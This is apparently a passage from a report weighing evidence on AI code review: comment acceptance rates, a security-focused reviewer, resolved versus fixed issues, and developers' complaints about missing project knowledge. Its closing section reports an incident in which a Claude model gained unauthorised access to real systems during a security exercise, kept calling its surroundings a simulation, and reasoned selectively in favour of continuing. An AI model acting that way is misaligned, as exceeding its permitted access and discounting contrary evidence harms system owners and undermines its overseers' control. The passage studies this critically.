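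An earlier comparison, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), found that developers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from human reviewers, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI, depending on the tool. Because the comparison includes only valid comments, false alarms can't explain the gap. Developers may have found the AI comments less important or paid less attention to them.

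Acceptance can be much higher for a specialised tool. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a system that looks for security problems. Its developers tried it for one week in two production lines. In one line, programmers accepted 84% of its comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. The previous tool's rates work out at about 49% and 39%. In the other line, acceptance remained low. A week is too short to tell whether either team shipped fewer security bugs.

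At Beko, a home appliance manufacturer, developers marked 73.8% of automated code review comments as resolved, but this may not mean that they fixed anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion is different from fixing the problem, and that a system has to examine the later code to confirm a fix.

Developers' complaints suggest one reason for the false alarms. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers said the AI gave wrong feedback because it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project or hadn't considered relevant code outside the proposed change. Others said it missed important issues. Without that unwritten knowledge, an AI reviewer could easily object to a choice the team had agreed on, and also approve one that broke an unwritten rule.

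None of these reports compares the number of defects that reached users from similar changes with and without AI review, so they can't show how many bugs the reviewers prevented, how many they missed, or how often a developer made sound code worse by following a bad comment. A team could answer these questions by randomly assigning some changes to AI review and tracking both groups for several months.

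### A false premise that survived the evidence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed pieces of this evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each piece was real, and nobody had asked the model this during the exercise. A model's written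 reasoning may also differ from what drives its actions, and Anthropic found signs that the model had reasoned selectively in favour of continuing. In this one long run, the model kept relying on a premise from its instructions despite a great deal of contrary evidence. The incident didn't test any verification method, so it can't show whether an independent check partway through would have changed the outcome.
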